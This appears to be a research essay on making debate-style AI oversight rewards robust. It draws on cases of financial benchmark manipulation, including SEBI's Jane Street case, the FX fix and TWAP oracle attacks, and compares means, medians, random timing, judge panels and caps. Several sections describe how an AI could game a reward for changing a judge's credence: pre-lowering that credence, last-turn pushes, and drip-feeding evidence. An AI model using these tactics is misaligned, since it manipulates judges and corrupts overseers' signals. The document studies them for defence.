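Jane Street has denied the allegations before a tribunal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal was still considering the firm's request for more of SEBI's records.

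SEBI's figures also leave some doubt about how far the selling moved the settlement price. That price came from trades in shares, but only 1.6 billion of the 28 billion rupees was in shares, so most of any effect must have been indirect. In futures on individual bank shares, SEBI's measure of price impact was −1,109 for Jane Street and +1,183 for everyone else, so other traders may have offset much of Jane Street's impact. The case shows how someone could try to manipulate a price averaged over a long window, but it is weaker evidence that the attempt worked.

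SEBI also describes a pattern that averaging the closing price would only partly address. It alleges that on the morning of 17 January 2024, Jane Street bought 44 billion rupees of bank shares and futures, which raised the index and made bets against it cheaper. The firm placed those bets and then sold the shares and futures. It lost 0.6 billion rupees on them but made 7.3 billion on options.

An AI can similarly exploit a reward for signed change by manipulating the judge's credence before the first reading. If it talks the judge down from 0.5 to 0.3 before that reading, then back up to 0.5, it earns 0.2 without changing the judge's mind overall. Averaging the later readings doesn't prevent this, so the overseer has to record the starting credence before the AI has any contact with the judge.

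### A wider window for currency prices

The best-studied change to a settlement window was to the 4 pm fix, a daily set of exchange rates that investment funds use to value their holdings. In 2013 the press reported allegations that banks were colluding to rig these rates. On 15 February 2015 the fix's administrator widened the window from one minute to five. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) explains that a wider window includes more trades, so each manipulated trade has less influence.

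Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), in *Fixing the Fix?*, studied the change using data that identified individual trading firms. Price reversals around the fix shrank throughout the period they examined and disappeared from 2015. The wider window can't explain the decline that preceded it, which may be due more to the scandal. In simulations, a few extreme trades moved the five-minute fix about half as far as they moved the one-minute fix. Both movements were below 0.01%, partly because the fix already used medians.

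The wider window made it harder for honest traders to match the fix. Funds often try to trade at exactly the fix, but the price at any one moment tends to be further from the middle of a five-minute range than of a one-minute range. The typical gap between traders' average price and the fix rose from 0.012% to 0.071%, partly because the gaps between buying and selling prices widened. Similarly, the longer an overseer's window, the further the average can be from the judge's final belief.

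Researchers disagree somewhat about the value of even longer windows. *To fix or not to fix, the Fix* (Benenchia, Galati and Lepone, 2025) examined prices from 2015 to 2023 and found that windows of ten or twenty minutes would make the fix only slightly more robust. *Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate* describes a modelling study in which dealers moved prices less with a twenty-minute window than with a one-minute window, and the length of the window mattered far more than how the formula weighted the prices within it.

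Some of the temporary price movement seems to have shifted inside the wider window. Banks began using algorithms to spread customers' orders over the five minutes, which made their trading easier to predict. If the price rises in the first minute, other traders can guess that more buying is coming and buy first. Euromoney's *Trading is predictable during WM 4pm fix, says Pragma* cites figures from the trading company Pragma Securities showing that, at the end of a quarter, prices continued in the direction of the first minute's move by about 0.10%, then reversed by about 0.06%. FX Markets' *WM/Reuters window is more open to exploitation* reports Pragma's view that the wider window had made the calculation easier to exploit.

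These traders may have profited from predictable orders without trying to change the fix, but the window still contained price movements that soon reversed. An overseer could create a similar opportunity by showing the AI each reading as it comes in, because the AI could see which argument was working and repeat it for the rest of the window.

### When one extreme reading controls the average

Price averages have a further weakness because prices have no upper limit. Blockchain lending services use automatic price feeds, called oracles, to value the assets that borrowers pledge. Many of these services have used a time-weighted average of prices on Uniswap, a blockchain exchange.

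ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives an example with 100 readings of an asset whose true price is 1. An attacker who wants the average to be 2 could hold the price at 2 for all 100 readings, losing money each time other traders push it back, or could raise the price to 101 for one reading and leave it at 1 for the other 99. The average in the second case is also (101 + 99)/100 = 2. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, showed that a brief spike like this can cost less than holding the price up, contrary to the common assumption that the cost grows in proportion to the length of the averaging window.

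A judge's credence can't rise above 1, so one reading out of 100 can raise an average of 0.5 by at most 0.005. The overseer loses this protection by averaging a quantity that has no upper limit. For example, people sometimes combine probabilities by averaging their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If nine readings are 0.5 and one is 0.999999, the average log odds correspond to a credence of 0.80, while the average of the credences is 0.55.

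The price average also depended on other traders having a chance to respond. In 2022 the Ethereum blockchain changed how it chooses who assembles each block, or batch, of transactions, which let people know up to 12.8 minutes in advance when their turn would come. Someone with two turns in a row could raise the price at the end of one block and bring it back down at the start of the next, before anyone else could trade. ChainSecurity calculated that a participant with about $35 million staked on Ethereum, then 0.15% of the total, would get two turns in a row about every 62 days.

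*TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* reports that the lending service Euler moved several markets to a different price feed because of this risk. Uniswap accepted that its averages had become less secure in theory, but argued that attacks on most of its newer averages weren't yet feasible. The newer averages use a geometric mean, so a single reading of 101 would raise the average from 1 to only about 1.05.

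In a debate, the equivalent danger is that the AI knows the judge's belief will be read before its opponent can reply. Averaging many readings won't help if they all come straight after the AI's own speeches.

### Using the median

The median is the middle reading when the readings are sorted by size. *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* explains that the median is appealing for price feeds because an extreme price has no effect unless an attacker can maintain it for half the window. In the ten-turn example, a push on the last turn earns nothing under the median and 0.03 under the mean. But the early push that fades still earns about 0.15, and an AI that can keep the judge's belief shifted for more than half the window earns the full 0.3. A true argument that arrives in the second half may earn nothing.

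Whether a median is harder to manipulate than a mean depends on what determines the manipulator's costs. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) compares a cost that rises with the size of each change to a reading with a fixed cost for each reading changed. Suppose there are eleven equal readings and a manipulator wants to raise the result by 0.2.

| What each changed reading costs | Cheapest attack on the mean | Cheapest attack on the median |
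|---|---|---|
| The square of the increase | Raise all eleven by 0.2, cost 0.44 | Raise six by 0.2, cost 0.24 |
| A fixed cost of 1 | Raise one by 2.2, cost 1 | Raise six by 0.2, cost 6 |

The mean is harder to attack than the median when large pushes take disproportionately more effort than small ones, while the median is harder to attack when effort depends only on how many readings are pushed. When both the size and the number of pushes matter, the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which ignores a set share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest.

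When the readings are credences, the median's advantage over the mean is smaller than the table suggests. Raising the mean of eleven readings by 0.2 takes a total increase of 2.2, and a reading that starts at 0.5 can rise by at most 0.5. A manipulator therefore has to change at least five readings to raise the mean by that much, compared with six for the median. Hernando-Veciana's model also assumes that each reading takes separate effort to change. If a single argument changes all the judge's later readings at once, neither the mean nor the median makes manipulation hard.

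A median also ignores useful information. In simulations by Evans and colleagues, it was a noisier estimate of the average price than a mean that left out the highest 5% and lowest 5% of prices. They suggest that such alternatives could be almost as robust as the median and much more accurate.

### Keeping the reading time secret

The overseer could take one reading, at a time the AI can't predict. If the reading is equally likely to follow any of n turns, a push that shifts the judge's belief by d for m of those turns has an m/n chance of counting. Its expected gain is d × m/n, the same as with averaging. Like averaging, secret timing therefore reduces the reward for pushes aimed at a known reading, but also for true arguments that come late.

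Randomising requires the judge to answer only once, so asking is less likely to affect the conversation, but the reward is noisier. Pushing the judge's belief by 0.3 on the last turn gets a reward of 0.3 in one conversation out of ten and nothing in the other nine, so the AI may need more training conversations to learn that this is rarely rewarded.

The overseer can go further and end the debate at a random point, so that neither side can plan to have the last word. Suppose a misleading speech raises the judge's credence to 0.9, and the opponent's reply would lower it to 0.3. If the debate ends before the reply with probability h, the speaker expects

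0.9h + 0.3(1 − h)

When h is below one-third, this is less than the 0.5 it would get by staying silent. With a 20% chance of ending after each speech, the misleading speech earns 0.42 on average. The drawback of this protection is that the overseer cuts off one honest reply in five.

The administrator of the 4 pm fix already uses a confidential method to select one trade from each second, so manipulators can't be sure their trade will count. India has gone further for shares that have futures or options. SEBI's *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026) replaced their thirty-minute average with an auction that stops accepting orders at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30 pm. SEBI began consulting on the change in December 2024, before its order against Jane Street. After that order, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggested keeping the average but lengthening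 the window or limiting how much each firm could trade.

The auction began on 3 August 2026. On 24 August, Business Today's *CAS case* (2026) reported that SEBI had made allegations against a JPMorgan unit in another case, this one centred on the auction, and that the unit was likely to argue that its breach was technical. The allegations don't prove that random timing failed, but a two-minute range only makes it difficult to time an order to the last second. Someone can still place an order before 3:28 and leave it there.

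An AI might recognise a secret reading if the overseer interrupts the conversation to ask for the judge's credence. With an AI judge, the overseer can avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation, as Liu and colleagues did.

### Asking several judges

Using several judges can protect against an argument that exploits one judge's particular weaknesses, but only if the overseer combines their credences in the right way. Suppose a trick raises a judge's credence by 0.4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise has no effect. The expected reward from one judge is 0.12. Averaging the credences of five judges doesn't change this, because the trick still works on 30% of them on average.

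The median works better here because the trick has to fool at least three of the five judges. If the judges are independent, this happens about 16% of the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.065. However, a trick that works on 70% of judges would fool a majority about 84% of the time and earn 0.33, up from 0.28 with one judge. A median therefore encourages an AI to look for weaknesses that most judges share, so a panel of copies of one model would offer little protection.

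An overseer can combine several judges with several readings. FOW's *Safeguarding Bitcoin benchmarks* describes a Bitcoin reference price calculated by dividing a time window into equal periods, taking the volume-weighted median price in each, and averaging the medians. For a belief-change reward, the overseer could take the median of five judges' beliefs after each of ten turns and average the ten medians. Manipulation on the last turn would not increase the reward if it fooled only two judges, and would increase it by at most 0.03 if it raised three judges' beliefs by 0.3. Manipulation that fooled three judges from the first turn onward would still increase the reward by up to 0.3.

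### Capping the reward for each step

A cap limits the reward an AI can earn from one sudden, large change in the judge's credence. With a cap of 0.1 per turn, an AI that moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 with one argument earns 0.1 instead of 0.4.

Capping both gains and losses creates a new way to exploit the signed-change rule. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and the AI raises the judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.1. The opponent then refutes everything in one speech, returning the judge to 0.5. The AI earned 0.4 but loses only 0.1, so it keeps 0.3 and can start again. The overseer can prevent this by capping only gains.

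That still gives the AI a reason to release strong evidence in small pieces. If a document moves the judge's belief from 0.5 to 1, the AI earns 0.1 for showing it all at once but 0.5 for revealing it in five equal steps.

The overseer could instead limit how far the final credence can be from the average of earlier readings. In India's closing auction, for example, the price can't differ by more than 3% from the average between 3:00 and 3:15 pm. If a judge's earlier readings average 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, a last-turn push to 0.9 counts as 0.6. The AI no longer gains by splitting up evidence on the last turn, but the limit also applies to honest last-turn arguments. If the AI has already raised the earlier average to 0.8, a final credence of 0.9 counts in full.
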